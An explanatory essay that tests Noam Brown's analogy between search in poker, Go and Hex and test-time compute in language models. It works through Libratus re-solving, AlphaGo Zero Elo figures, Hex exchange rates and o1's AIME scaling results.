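# Does the success of search in poker and Go predict what language models gain from thinking longer?

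## What is the argument, and who made it?

Test-time compute, also called inference compute, is the computation an AI system uses to answer one question or choose one move after its training has finished. Programs for chess, Go and poker have long used a lot of it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, at first used very little. Their developers spent many millions of dollars on training, and the model then produced each answer immediately, for less than a cent. That changed in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a language model that works through a problem in writing before it replies. The other leading developers soon released similar models.

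Noam Brown, one of the researchers behind o1, had used games to argue for such a change before it came. As a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, he co-created Libratus, the first program to defeat top professionals at two-player no-limit poker. He later co-created Pluribus, which did the same at tables with more players. He argues that poker and Go programs became far stronger once they could search before each move, and that language models should gain in a similar way from more computation per question. The argument depends heavily on how similar the two cases are, and judging that requires knowing how both kinds of system work.

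### A Go position and a counting question

Picture a Go board in the middle of a game. It is Black's turn, and White has nearly surrounded a group of black stones in one corner. A stone on the right point saves the group; a stone anywhere else loses it. Beside the board, put a question from a mathematics test: how many of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 3 or by 5, but not by 15? (The answer is 401.)

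The policy is the part of a system that proposes the next move or word without search. In a modern Go program, it is a neural network that takes in the board and assigns a probability to every legal move, such as 45% to one point in the corner, 30% to the point next to it, and very little to anywhere else. A program that just plays the most likely move can play instantly. A language model is also a policy. It takes in the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The software draws one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. If the user demands only a number in reply to the counting question, the model has a token or two to get it right, and 467 is an easy mistake because it is the count before removing the multiples of 15.

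A Go program also has a value function, a learned estimate of a player's chance of winning from a given position. For the board above it might return 0.38, meaning that Black would win about 38 of 100 games from there. The counterpart in mathematics would be a scorer that reads half a solution and estimates the chance that its final answer will be 401.

Search in these games also uses a simulator, a procedure that gives the exact state that follows from each action. In Go, the rules are the simulator. They determine the new position after a stone is placed and any captured stones are removed, so a program can try out a move without playing it. Adding a line to a half-written solution also has a definite result, a longer text, but there are no rules for checking whether the new line is true.

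Search means examining possible continuations before committing to a move or an answer. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of continuations step by step. In the version that DeepMind later settled on, each round starts at the current position and follows the branches downward. At every branch, the search favours moves that the policy rates highly and moves that have turned out well in earlier rounds, with an allowance for moves it has seldom tried. When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds that position, runs the value function on it, and averages the estimate into the record of every move along the path. After thousands of rounds, the program plays the move it has tried most often. In the corner fight, the policy's 45% favourite will get most of the early visits. But if White has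 an answer to it four moves deep, then once the search finds that answer, the averages along that branch fall, the visits shift to the neighbouring point, and the program plays a move that its policy alone would have passed over.

A language model has no such tree unless someone builds one around it, but it can write intermediate text before its answer, called a chain of thought. For the counting question, it might write that there are 333 multiples of 3, 200 multiples of 5 and 66 multiples of 15, that the 66 appear in both lists, and that removing them from both leaves 267 plus 134, which is 401. In a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Akkaya compared this to the pencil and paper that most people need for an integral. Each token requires another run of the network, and later tokens can build on earlier ones, so a longer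 chain of thought is one way of using more test-time compute.

Another method is sampling. Because the software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, the same question yields a different solution each time. Suppose that of fifty solutions, thirty end in 401, fifteen in 467 and the rest in other numbers. We can then pick the most common answer or use a verifier, which is anything that accepts, rejects or scores a candidate answer. For this question, a few lines of code that go through the thousand numbers and count would be a perfect verifier. For most questions nobody can write such code, so the verifier is a learned scorer or a second model, which will sometimes accept a wrong answer (a false positive).

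A reasoning model is a language model whose developers have used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to make it write a long chain of thought before answering. *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, Liu's notes on a talk Brown gave at Stanford University in 2026, gives the aim of this training as choosing the model's parameters to maximise the average of R(x, y), where x is the question, y is the model's text and R is the reward. In the method Liu describes, the trainers sample several solutions to the same question and reinforce those that score well relative to the rest of the group. If R only checks whether the final answer is 401, the formula doesn't specify what the intermediate text should look like, so the model picks up whatever writing habits tend to lead to rewarded answers.

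### How Brown came to the argument

Brown traces the idea to a 2015 match in which his group's program at Carnegie Mellon lost by a wide margin to four of the world's best poker players over 80,000 hands. He described it in his TED talk, *AI Won't Plateau — if We Give It Time To Think*, given in San Francisco on 22 October 2024. The program had played almost a trillion hands in training, according to VoiceTube's captions of the talk, but in the match it took about ten milliseconds over every decision, however hard. The professionals had played perhaps ten million hands in their lives, and they thought for minutes about difficult decisions. Brown ran experiments in which the program also took longer over difficult decisions. He estimated that this improved its play as much as 100,000 times more training would have, a gain so large that he first thought it was a bug. His group rebuilt the program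 around search, and in 2017 the new version, Libratus, beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands.

Brown did not at first expect language models to follow soon. In *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a June 2025 interview on the Latent Space podcast, he recalled a meal in late 2021 with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist. Sutskever asked him how far away he thought artificial general intelligence was. Brown said it was quite far, because language models were general but had no general way of reasoning, and making them ever larger would become too expensive before it led to superintelligence. He expected the missing method to take a long time to find. Sutskever agreed that the field needed one but, as Brown remembers it, thought "maybe it's not that hard". Brown now says he was wrong on this point. He did not know then that Sutskever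 and others at OpenAI were already working on the problem. This account relies on Brown's memory of the conversation three and a half years later.

By February 2023 Brown was making the case in public. He was then at FAIR, Meta's AI laboratory, where he had led the research on Cicero, a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy. In the Imbue podcast *Noam Brown, FAIR*, he pointed out that researchers were making language models larger and training them more while "the inference cost is still fixed". He expected "huge, huge gains" if someone could find a way to use extra computation when answering. The obstacle was that the methods he and others had used in poker and Go were each specific to their game, and language would need what he called a truly general one.

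When he joined OpenAI that July, he made the argument again in a series of Twitter posts. He wrote that he would now try to make the methods from his work on games general, and that success might one day bring language models a thousand times better than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. He acknowledged that answers might also become a thousand times slower and more expensive, but asked what people would pay for a new cancer drug or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to settle since 1859. He has repeated that question ever since.

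Brown told Latent Space that the evidence inside OpenAI became conclusive for him around October or November 2023. Not everyone there agreed about what they had found. Many of his colleagues had turned to reinforcement learning because they expected to run short of training data before computing power, and they valued the new method for getting more out of the data rather than for its use of test-time compute. None of this was public when Brown lectured in Seattle on 23 May 2024, though by his later account he had been convinced for half a year. The abstract of Brown (2024), *Parables on the Power of Planning in AI*, credits search and planning with a key role in the successes at chess, Go and Diplomacy, and promises only to point to "potential future applications" in machine learning more broadly.

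OpenAI released o1 that September. *Learning to reason with LLMs* reported that the model's performance rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking. The researchers had not built a tree search into it. Brown told Sequoia Capital that they had discussed at length how to get a language model to notice its own errors and try another approach. Then, as a baseline, they had the model think for longer, and the behaviour they wanted appeared without any special design. His colleague Hunter Lightman recalled reading chains of thought in which the model stopped, wrote that a step was wrong and went back. He had doubted he would ever see this in a system that only predicts the next token.

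Brown himself drew the comparison with games in the same interview. He said AlphaGo was noticeably worse than top human players if it had to move instantly. (He put its thinking time at 30 seconds per move in the interview and a couple of minutes in the TED talk.) But AlphaGo got its strength from Monte Carlo tree search, which works well in Go and does not work in poker. He thought o1 was new because its way of thinking for longer carried over from one domain to another.

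Brown added an argument about cost to the October talk. The best models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and less than a cent to query. He cited 2021 research on games in which ten times more thinking was worth roughly ten times more training. If language models behaved the same way, a developer could improve one by spending billions on training instead of hundreds of millions, or ten cents per question instead of one. He asked those who still expected AI to level off whether they wanted to bet. Suppose that training costs $100 million and an answer costs one cent. Ten times the training adds $900 million, and ten times the thinking adds nine cents to each answer. The extra thinking is then cheaper until the model has answered ten billion questions, and for longer if the larger model also costs more to run. A popular chatbot may well answer that many, but a laboratory with one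 hard theorem to prove will not, which is why Brown's examples are cancer treatments and the Riemann hypothesis.

By June 2025 Brown was also describing the limits of the comparison with AlphaGo. He told Latent Space that AlphaGo and its successors were developed in three steps. DeepMind first trained a network on human games, then added search at the moment of play, and finally had the program play against itself until it was far better than any human. For language models, training on internet text is the equivalent of the first step and reasoning is the equivalent of the second, but the third does not transfer so easily. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a program that learns from playing itself converges on a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. Mathematics has no opponent. If one model set problems for another to solve, the setter could win by asking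 for products of 30-digit numbers, which are hard but teach nothing of interest. So Brown defends the analogy for search at the moment of use, but does not extend it to self-play.

Brown's 2026 Stanford lecture, *RL for LLMs*, gives the most complete version of the argument. He goes from poker to Go, then asks whether there is a general way to scale inference compute in language models. He answers by showing how working times have grown. o1 worked for seconds, its successor o3 for minutes, and the model with which OpenAI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad for hours. Scaffolds, which are software that calls a model repeatedly on one task, now run for days or weeks. Near the end, Brown returns to his old question of how much one would spend on computation to see the Riemann hypothesis proved. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, has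 since announced such a proof, on 20 November 2026, which he found with the company's model Claude, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

### Premises and conclusion

Put together from these statements, the argument runs as follows.

1. In several games, programs became far stronger when they spent computation on search before each move.
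2. The improvement was as large as many powers of ten of extra training would have brought.
3. A language model that answers straight off is like a game program that plays from its policy alone. Its developers have put their computation into training and left test-time compute almost untouched.
4. Many valuable questions reward longer thought, because a good answer to them is easier to recognise than to produce.
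5. There is a way to spend more computation on a question in language that does not depend on the rules of one game.
6. The underlying model is already able enough for the extra computation to help.

Therefore language models will gain from test-time compute much as the game programs did.

The first two premises are about the past, and anyone can check them against the published measurements. The third was clearly true in 2023. The fourth is a restriction that Brown has always attached to the argument. He told Sequoia Capital that two years of thought will not improve anyone's answer about the capital of Bhutan, whereas in a Sudoku one can try possibilities until one fits, and a correct grid is easy to recognise. He calls this a gap between generating and verifying, and he places all problems on a scale from those like Sudoku to those like naming Bhutan's capital. The fifth premise was a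 hope in February 2023, but Brown has treated it as fact since o1.

Brown considers the sixth condition underrated. He told Latent Space that if researchers had tried to build a reasoning model on GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, they would have gained almost nothing. A pigeon that thinks about chess for a thousand years will not get better at chess. He admits that he has not measured where the threshold lies, and he relies on the common experience that chain of thought did nothing for very small models and began to help larger ones. The condition is plausible, and it explains why reasoning models arrived when they did, but it also weakens the argument. If thinking could replace training at a fixed rate, GPT-2 could match a later model by thinking for long enough. Brown's condition implies that it could not, so the rate must depend on how good the model already is. A rate measured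 in a strong Go program therefore need not hold for a language model, or for the same language model two years on. The condition could also become an excuse. Whenever extra thinking fails to help, a defender can reply that the base model was too weak, and no result could show otherwise unless the threshold is fixed beforehand.

A more general thesis underlies all six premises. Brown closes the Stanford slides with a passage from "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton concluded from seventy years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers kept building human knowledge into their programs, and simpler methods that could use more computing power kept overtaking them. He named two methods that seem to scale without limit, search and learning. *o1 a technical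 primer*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that search was easy to forget in the years when developers improved language models mainly by enlarging them. It describes o1 as a return to search, which the model does implicitly through its chain of thought, with no explicit search algorithm. Brown also applies the lesson to his own field. He told Latent Space that before reasoning models, engineers had built elaborate systems that called an ordinary model many times to imitate reasoning, and that the new models made much of that work unnecessary. Sutton's thesis supports the argument only loosely, though, because it gives a reason to expect that search will eventually help language models, once someone finds a general form of it, but no estimate of how much.

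### Three claims and how to test them

The conclusion, "much as the game programs did", runs together three claims of rising strength.

1. More test-time compute will help language models.
2. The gain will equal that of many powers of ten of extra training.
3. The gain will continue as test-time compute grows, up to very hard open problems.

Brown makes the first claim outright in every statement from 2023 on. He tends to imply the second: he gives the figure for games, a thousand to a hundred thousand times, but says only that reasoning in language models is like scaling up compute "by a ton". The cancer drug, the Riemann hypothesis and the offer of a bet all depend on the third. One can accept the first and reject the others, and people often disagree about Brown's argument because they have different claims in mind.

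All three start with an induction from a few games and extend it to language by analogy. The games are chess, Go and poker, to which Brown adds Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and Diplomacy. The sample is small but varied. Chess and Go show the players everything, poker hides the opponent's cards, and Diplomacy depends on negotiation. Monte Carlo tree search works well in Go and fails in poker, yet thinking before acting helped in both, which suggests that the benefit does not depend on one algorithm. But the need for different algorithms also weakens the induction. DeepMind's later program AlphaZero used the same tree search for Go and chess, where nothing is hidden, while poker needed its own form of search. The games also have fixed rules and an undisputed result at the end, which language tends to lack. The analogy is only as strong as language's likeness to the games in the features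 that made search useful. If search helped in Go because the program could simulate any move without error, then Go is weak evidence about essays and better evidence about formal proofs.

Since September 2024, the first claim has depended less on the analogy, because anyone with access to a reasoning model can vary its thinking time and compare the results. It would count against the claim if the same model, with the same training, did no better on a broad range of hard problems when given ten times more computation per question. Comparing o1 with an older model is not enough, because OpenAI changed both the reinforcement learning and the length of the thinking, and the comparison cannot separate their effects. The definition of reasoning also matters. Brown told Sequoia Capital that he defines reasoning problems as those that benefit from longer thought, though he allowed that others define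 reasoning differently. Under his definition, longer thought helps with reasoning regardless of experimental results. To keep the claim refutable, researchers have to choose the problems in advance by some other criterion, such as how much easier their answers are to check than to find.

Testing the second claim means estimating how much more training a model that answers instantly would need to match one that thinks at length. A factor of ten would make the claim false, though the first claim would still hold, while a factor of ten thousand would mean Brown is right about the size of the effect. Nobody can afford to train a frontier model ten thousand times larger to check, so any such figure relies on extrapolating well past the last measured point. The factor will also vary with the task. It is close to one for recalling birth dates, since a model without web access either knows the date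 or doesn't, however long it thinks.

The evidence against the third claim would be a ceiling, a level of difficulty beyond which problems remain unsolved and more computation doesn't help. Diminishing returns, which Brown conceded to Sequoia Capital in 2024, are compatible with steady progress: if every tenfold increase in thinking brings the same improvement, each further unit of computation brings less than the one before, but performance keeps improving. The claim is meaningful only for amounts of computation that someone could pay for and wait for. With unlimited time, as Brown remarked in the same interview, one could try every possible proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, until one worked. Lightman added that the hardest open problems might really take a thousand years of thinking, and that nobody yet knew. Brown told Latent Space that a model that thinks for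 three weeks also takes three weeks to evaluate, and that researchers often need one result before they can design the next experiment. He called this the strongest case for expecting slow progress.

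## How much did search add in poker, Go and Hex?

Brown's figure of 100,000 comes from poker. Searching ahead is harder in poker than in Go because the program cannot see the opponent's cards, so it does not know exactly which position it is searching from.

The version of poker discussed here is heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, in which two players each get two private cards and bet in four rounds. Three public cards appear before the second round (the flop), a fourth before the third round (the turn) and a fifth before the last (the river). A player may bet any number of chips up to all they have left. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in their *Science* paper on Libratus, put the number of decision points at 10¹⁶¹, so no computer could visit them all.

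### Re-solving a hand during play

Poker programs therefore start from a blueprint, a strategy computed before play for a simplified version of the game. To simplify the game, designers allow only certain bet sizes, so that the program treats a $101 bet as a $100 bet. They also sort similar hands into buckets and give every hand in a bucket the same strategy. For Libratus, Brown and Sandholm sorted the 55 million possible situations on the turn into 2.5 million buckets, and the 2.4 billion on the river into 1.25 million. The program then played simulated hands against itself. For each action, it kept a tally, called regret, of how much more it would have won by choosing that action in the past, and it picked actions with higher regret more often. Over enough hands, the average of its play approaches an equilibrium of the simplified game, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve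 on alone.

A Go program can improve on its training by examining only the current board. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, use a coin game to show why this fails in poker. Only the first player sees how a coin lands. She can sell the coin, which earns her 50 cents if it shows heads and costs her 50 cents if it shows tails, or she can play on. If she plays on, the second player guesses the side, and the loser pays the winner a dollar. If he always guessed heads, she would sell on heads, play on with tails, and average 75 cents. His best strategy is to guess heads a quarter of the time, which holds her average to zero. If the selling prices are swapped, so that tails earns the 50 cents, the guessing part of the game stays the same, but he should guess heads three quarters of the time. His best strategy therefore depends on the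 payoffs in a part of the game that she did not choose.

Libratus deals with this by using the blueprint as a summary of everything outside the current hand. Suppose four public cards are on the table and the opponent has just made an odd-sized bet. The program uses the blueprint to work out how likely each player is to have reached this point with each possible pair of cards. It then builds a new model of the rest of the hand that includes the odd bet and treats every pair separately instead of grouping pairs into buckets. For each pair the opponent might hold, the model also lets the opponent stop playing and collect what that pair is worth under the blueprint. Libratus solves this model with much the same regret calculation as before and plays the solution. If the new strategy were weak against a particular pair, the opponent in the model would play on with that pair and stop with the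 others, so the solver would have to correct the weakness. Libratus repeats this process after the next unexpected bet.

Researchers call re-solving with such exits safe. The unsafe kind leaves them out and simply trusts that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far. (Libratus takes that shortcut once, on first reaching the turn, and uses the exits from then on.)

A crude blueprint can be good enough to build on because re-solving mainly needs its estimates of what each player should win, and these can be nearly right even when its moves are bad. Brown and Sandholm give an example from flop hold'em, a smaller game that ends after the second round of betting. They measure in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb), where the big blind is the larger of the two forced opening bets. They computed a blueprint from a simplified game 0.02% of the size of the real one. Its strategy for the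 first player was poor enough that a perfect opponent could beat it by 112 mbb. But its estimate of what the second player should win under perfect play was 35 mbb, close to the true figure of 37.

### Claudico and Libratus

For some years before 2015, research groups entered their programs in an annual computer poker competition, which Brown now says became a contest of scaling models. His own group's program, Claudico, dates from that period. Its blueprint took more than a million core hours on a supercomputer (Brown and Sandholm, 2015, *Claudico*).

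Brown says Claudico's defeat in 2015 turned him towards search. That April and May, the program played 20,000 hands against each of four professionals in a Pittsburgh casino. The organisers dealt every hand twice, with the sides reversed the second time, to reduce the effect of luck. The humans won by 732,713 chips, or 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands (about 92 mbb per hand). Ganzfried (2015), who built the program with Brown and Sandholm, calls this a relatively decisive win for the humans in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em Competition*, though it was significant at the 90% level but not at 95%. For comparison, he mentions a match between two human specialists that one of them won by 13.87 big blinds per 100 hands. Spice and Watts (2015), in *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest*, announced Claudico's result for the university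 and the casino as a statistical tie, and one of the four professionals, Jason Les, did finish behind the program.

In January 2017, Libratus played Les, Dong Kim (who had also faced Claudico) and two others. Over 120,000 hands in 20 days, it won by 147 mbb per hand, or 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands. The result was significant at the 99.98% level, and Libratus beat each of the four players individually.

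Within two years the Carnegie Mellon programs went from losing 92 mbb per hand to winning 147. Not all of that improvement came from search. Claudico already re-solved the river during play, and Doug Polk, one of its opponents, told Ganzfried he thought this was the strongest part of its game. Brown's recollection that the program took ten milliseconds over every decision presumably applies to the earlier rounds. Libratus also had a better method for computing its blueprint, about three times faster than the standard one, and a component that worked overnight on replies to the bet sizes its opponents had been using most.

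Ganzfried's account of Claudico's mistakes does include one that search could repair. In one hand the program folded an ace and a four before the flop, with about half its chips already in the pot. It needed to win only about one time in four for a call to be profitable, and it would have won about one time in three against the human's pair of nines. Claudico had rounded the human's raise down to a size in its blueprint, and from then on it played as if the pot were much smaller than it was. Re-solving starts from the true pot, but Claudico did it only on the river. Brown and Sandholm later measured this weakness in a version of flop hold'em by computing exploitability, which is how much more a strategy loses to a perfect opponent than optimal play would. Their program's exploitability fell from 1,465 mbb when it rounded bets missing from its blueprint to 119 mbb when it re-solved after them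 instead.

The cleanest test of search in the full game is in the Libratus paper. Brown and Sandholm kept the blueprint fixed and played it with and without search against Baby Tartanian8, the best earlier program. The blueprint alone lost by 8 ± 15 mbb per hand. With a standard clean-up that removes improbable actions, it won by 18 ± 21. With search, which re-solved the last two rounds, it won by 63 ± 28. Search therefore added 45 mbb per hand over the cleaned-up blueprint and 71 over the raw one. The margins of error are wide, but the gain is large compared with the 12 and 24 mbb per hand by which Baby Tartanian8 had beaten its two nearest rivals.

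### Where a factor of 100,000 can come from

Winnings against one opponent don't show how much extra training would match the gain from search. Exploitability is a better measure, because one can compare a coarse blueprint with search to a finer one without it and see where the two match. The subgame-solving paper cited on Brown's slide has the numbers for this comparison. Nobody can compute exploitability for full no-limit hold'em, so Brown and Sandholm used three smaller games: a small and a large version of flop hold'em, which differ in the bets they allow, and turn hold'em, which has three rounds. For each game they computed blueprints with few or many buckets, then re-solved as soon as the flop or the turn card was dealt. The table gives exploitability in mbb per hand, so lower is better, and the last column shows the strongest of their new methods.

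| Game | Buckets | Blueprint alone | With re-solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small flop hold'em | 200 | 88.69 | 9.56 |
| Small flop hold'em | 2,000 | 37.37 | 4.92 |
| Small flop hold'em | 30,000 | 9.13 | 1.73 |
| Large flop hold'em | 200 | 283.7 | 49.13 |
| Large flop hold'em | 2,000 | 165.2 | 37.22 |
| Large flop hold'em | 30,000 | 41.41 | 8.78 |
| Turn hold'em | 200 | 684.6 | 113.3 |
| Turn hold'em | 2,000 | 465.1 | 83.24 |
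| Turn hold'em | 20,000 | 345.5 | 70.68 |

In small flop hold'em, a blueprint with 200 buckets and re-solving (9.56) is almost as good as one with 30,000 buckets and no re-solving (9.13), so search helped nearly as much as making the blueprint 150 times finer. In the large version, the result for 200 buckets with re-solving falls between those of the two finer blueprints, and interpolating gives a factor of about 110. Both factors are within the range that Brown and Sandholm measured.

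Turn hold'em is different, because even the finest blueprint is three times as exploitable as the coarsest one with re-solving. To find a match, one has to extend the trend beyond the data. Going from 200 to 2,000 buckets divided exploitability by 1.47, and going from 2,000 to 20,000 divided it by 1.35. From 345.5 it would have to fall by another factor of 3.05 to reach 113.3. If each tenfold increase in buckets divides exploitability by r, the whole factor is

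100 × 10^(log 3.05 / log r),

where the 100 covers the step from 200 to 20,000. With r = 1.47 this takes another 2.9 tenfold increases and gives a factor of roughly 80,000. With r = 1.35 it takes 3.75 and gives about 560,000. The average of the two slopes gives about 180,000. This is a reconstruction of how a figure like 100,000 can arise, and Brown's own working may have been different.

The upper end of that range cannot be right. A factor of 560,000 means more than 110 million buckets, but the turn has only 55,190,538 distinct situations for each sequence of bets. With one bucket for each situation, the cards would no longer be simplified and exploitability would fall to about zero, so search in this game cannot be worth a factor of more than 276,000. The true curve must drop below the straight line some way before that point. The small flop game, where 30,000 buckets is already over 2%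 of the number of situations, shows the beginning of such a bend. A tenfold increase in buckets divided exploitability by 2.4 at first and by 3.3 later on. So the factor for turn hold'em is probably below the straight-line estimates, though the factor could be larger in the full game, which has 2.4 billion river situations.

The effect of search on the play itself varies much less than these factors. Re-solving divides exploitability by between 4.4 and 9.3 in all nine rows. The equivalent factor in buckets is 110 in one game and perhaps 100,000 in turn hold'em, mainly because extra buckets help so little there.

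The figure also depends heavily on the search method. Reach-Maxmargin, one of Brown and Sandholm's methods, is guaranteed to be no more exploitable than the blueprint. In turn hold'em it lowers the exploitability of the 200-bucket blueprint only to 424.4. A blueprint with about 4,000 buckets would achieve that without any search, so the factor is 20. Unsafe re-solving often did very well, but in large flop hold'em with 30,000 buckets it raised exploitability almost tenfold, from the blueprint's 41 to 397.

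A blueprint is a table, and what the program learns about one bucket doesn't help it with the others, whereas a neural network trained on some positions improves on similar ones. Making the table 100,000 times longer is therefore not equivalent to giving a network 100,000 times the parameters or training, and these experiments don't show how to convert between the two.

### AlphaGo Zero with and without search

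Go avoids the last problem because the policy there is itself a neural network. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Nature*, 2017) reports a tournament between AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself, and earlier versions of AlphaGo. With five seconds of search per move, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 on the Elo scale, on which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. Without search, playing whichever move the network gave the highest probability, it reached 3,055. That is slightly below the 3,144 of the early AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui, and far below the 3,739 of the version that beat Lee Sedol.

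The gap between the network with search and without it is 2,130 points. On the usual formula, a player who is D points behind can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)), so the bare network should win about one game in 210,000 against the same network with search. Nobody could measure such a low rate directly. The ratings come instead from results between players closer in strength. That method is reasonable, but it leaves the size of such a wide gap less certain than a four-digit figure implies.

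Expressing the gap as training compute requires an estimate of how many points the bare network would gain from a tenfold increase in that compute. People usually borrow the rate from Hex, which is about 500 points. At that rate, the 2,130-point gap equals 4.26 powers of ten, or a factor of about 18,000. Rounding the two ratings to 5,200 and 3,000 gives 25,000, so "roughly 20,000" is a fair summary. Brown's range for games goes up to 100,000, which would require a rate of 426 points per tenfold increase, or about 128 per doubling. That rate is quite possible for Go. Because the gap is so large, a small error in the rate changes the factor greatly, and lowering the rate from 500 to 426 multiplies the factor by more than five. The estimate also assumes that the rate stays constant, but no one has trained a Go network for 20,000 times longer to check.

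The bare network's training also relied on search. AlphaGo Zero ran a search of 1,600 simulations for every move of its practice games, and DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves that the search selected. Search therefore contributed a great deal to the network's 3,055 points. The 2,130 points measure only what more search adds during play to a network designed to guide search.

Like longer training, a better network design can improve play without more search time. Silver and colleagues found that, at five seconds per move, a newer type of network improved AlphaGo by over 600 points, and merging its policy and value networks added about another 600. Together, the two changes added more than half as many points as search did.

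### The exchange rate in Hex

The Hex rate comes from experiments that Andy Jones published in 2021. In Hex, two players place stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to join their own pair of opposite sides with an unbroken chain. The game suits this research because the board can be any size. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, varying the network size and the length of training. His main result was that the strength achievable with a given amount of compute falls predictably as the board grows, so researchers can use small-board experiments to predict results on larger boards, which take more compute. For the best models at each level of compute, ten times more training compute added about 500 Elo points, until play was close to perfect. At that rate, a player with twice its opponent's training compute would win about seven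 games in ten.

Jones also varied how much each trained model could search during play, so he could measure directly what can only be estimated from the poker and Go figures. A program with a tenth of the training could play equally well if it searched about 15 times as much. Brown's remark in his TED talk that ten times more thinking was worth roughly ten times more training is based on this 2021 research, but Jones's numbers put the equivalent at about seven times more training.

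Jones argues that training and search can substitute for each other because they work on problems of very different sizes. Training has to improve the network's choices across the whole distribution of positions it might meet, while search only has to improve the choice in the current position. Most of what a network learns in training is therefore of no use for any particular move, and a search that ignores all other positions can make up for a good deal of missing training. The same reasoning fits poker well, because a blueprint has to prepare for every hand that could arise, while the re-solver only has to work out the rest of the current one.

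At an exchange rate of 15 to 10, search must grow by a larger factor than the training it replaces. A Hex program would need 15⁵, or about 760,000, times more search to replace 10⁵, or 100,000, times more training. Search still seems to take little compute because it starts from so little, as a bare network evaluates only one position per move. In the first, three-day training run of AlphaGo Zero, 1,600 simulations took about 0.4 seconds, so a program could multiply its compute per move by 1,600 and still answer in less than half a second.

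Training takes far more computation than searching for a single move. In that run the program played 4.9 million games against itself, which took about 1.6 trillion network evaluations if a game lasts about 200 moves. Ten times as much training would take another 14 trillion. At Jones's rate, searching 15 times as much could replace that extra training, and would add 22,400 evaluations to each move. The extra search would use less computation in total until the program had made about 630 million moves, or played around six million games.

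AlphaGo Zero allows a rough check of how well a rate measured in Hex carries over to another game. In five seconds, the smaller network from the three-day run would complete about 20,000 simulations. The final network was twice as deep, so it may have completed about 10,000. By Jones's exchange rate, 10,000 times more search should replace about 2,500 times more training. The calculation from Elo ratings gave 18,000 times, which is about seven times as much, even though both estimates start from measurements on Hex and refer to the same Go program. Both support the claim that search was worth several powers of ten of training, but they are too imprecise to settle how many.

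### Where the gains level off

Jones's exchange rate describes many models taken together. When he held any single network fixed and varied its search, its strength followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, and then levelling off. In principle, a tree search with unlimited time would find perfect play in any finite game, however bad the network, so the flat part is not an absolute ceiling. But with any realistic amount of computation, more search can improve a given network's play only so far. In the example above, search would probably reach that limit long before it had increased 760,000-fold.

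Chess shows the slow start and steep middle of such a curve. Alsakka (2026) froze a small chess network of 3.45 million parameters and measured it against the chess engine Stockfish at a range of settings. Without search, the network rated 2,448. Searching with 800 simulations per move added 286 points, or about 30 for each doubling of the search. Each further doubling added about 55, and at 12,800 simulations the network reached 2,967 with no sign of flattening. The total gain of 519 points is a quarter of AlphaGo Zero's, for a search that may have been about as long. At Hex's rate of 500 points per tenfold increase in training, it would match the gain from 11 times more training. The rating scales and networks differ, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but the result suggests that search does not match several powers of ten more training in every game.

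The levelling off also explains why the game programs that improved the most combined search with training. AlphaGo Zero played 29 million practice games over 40 days, and each newly trained network gave the search a better starting point.

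## Did language models gain as much from thinking longer?

OpenAI's announcement of o1 includes two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME, a 15-question mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. Accuracy rises with the computation OpenAI used for reinforcement learning in one chart, and with the computation o1 used on each question in the other. Both charts have a logarithmic horizontal axis, and their points lie close to a straight line.

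OpenAI left the numbers off those axes, but the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), worked out that each covers a factor of about 100. Over that range, longer thinking raised o1's score from roughly 20% to 80%, while more reinforcement learning raised it from roughly 33% to 66%. Because the training line is about half as steep, Ord estimates that matching the gain from 100 times more thinking would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

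The thinking chart tests the first claim directly, because only the budget changes and the model stays the same. The claim clearly holds on AIME, though with the diminishing returns that Brown concedes. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that drawing more random samples gives a line of the same shape, so the chart alone can't show that o1 does anything cleverer. The essay guesses that it does, since OpenAI would hardly have needed so long to develop it otherwise.

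OpenAI also published the models' AIME scores with a single sample, with the most common answer among 64 samples, and with the answer a learned scorer chose from 1,000 samples.

| Model | One sample | Vote of 64 | 1,000 samples, re-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% | not reported |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% | not reported |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% | 93% |

The 9.3% for GPT-4o comes from the announcement's appendix; the main text gives 12%. Voting used 64 times more computation and raised GPT-4o's score by four points. A single sample from o1 scored 61 points higher than GPT-4o did with voting. Voting is a weak method that levels off early, but the comparison still suggests that extra computation does little for a model not trained to use it.

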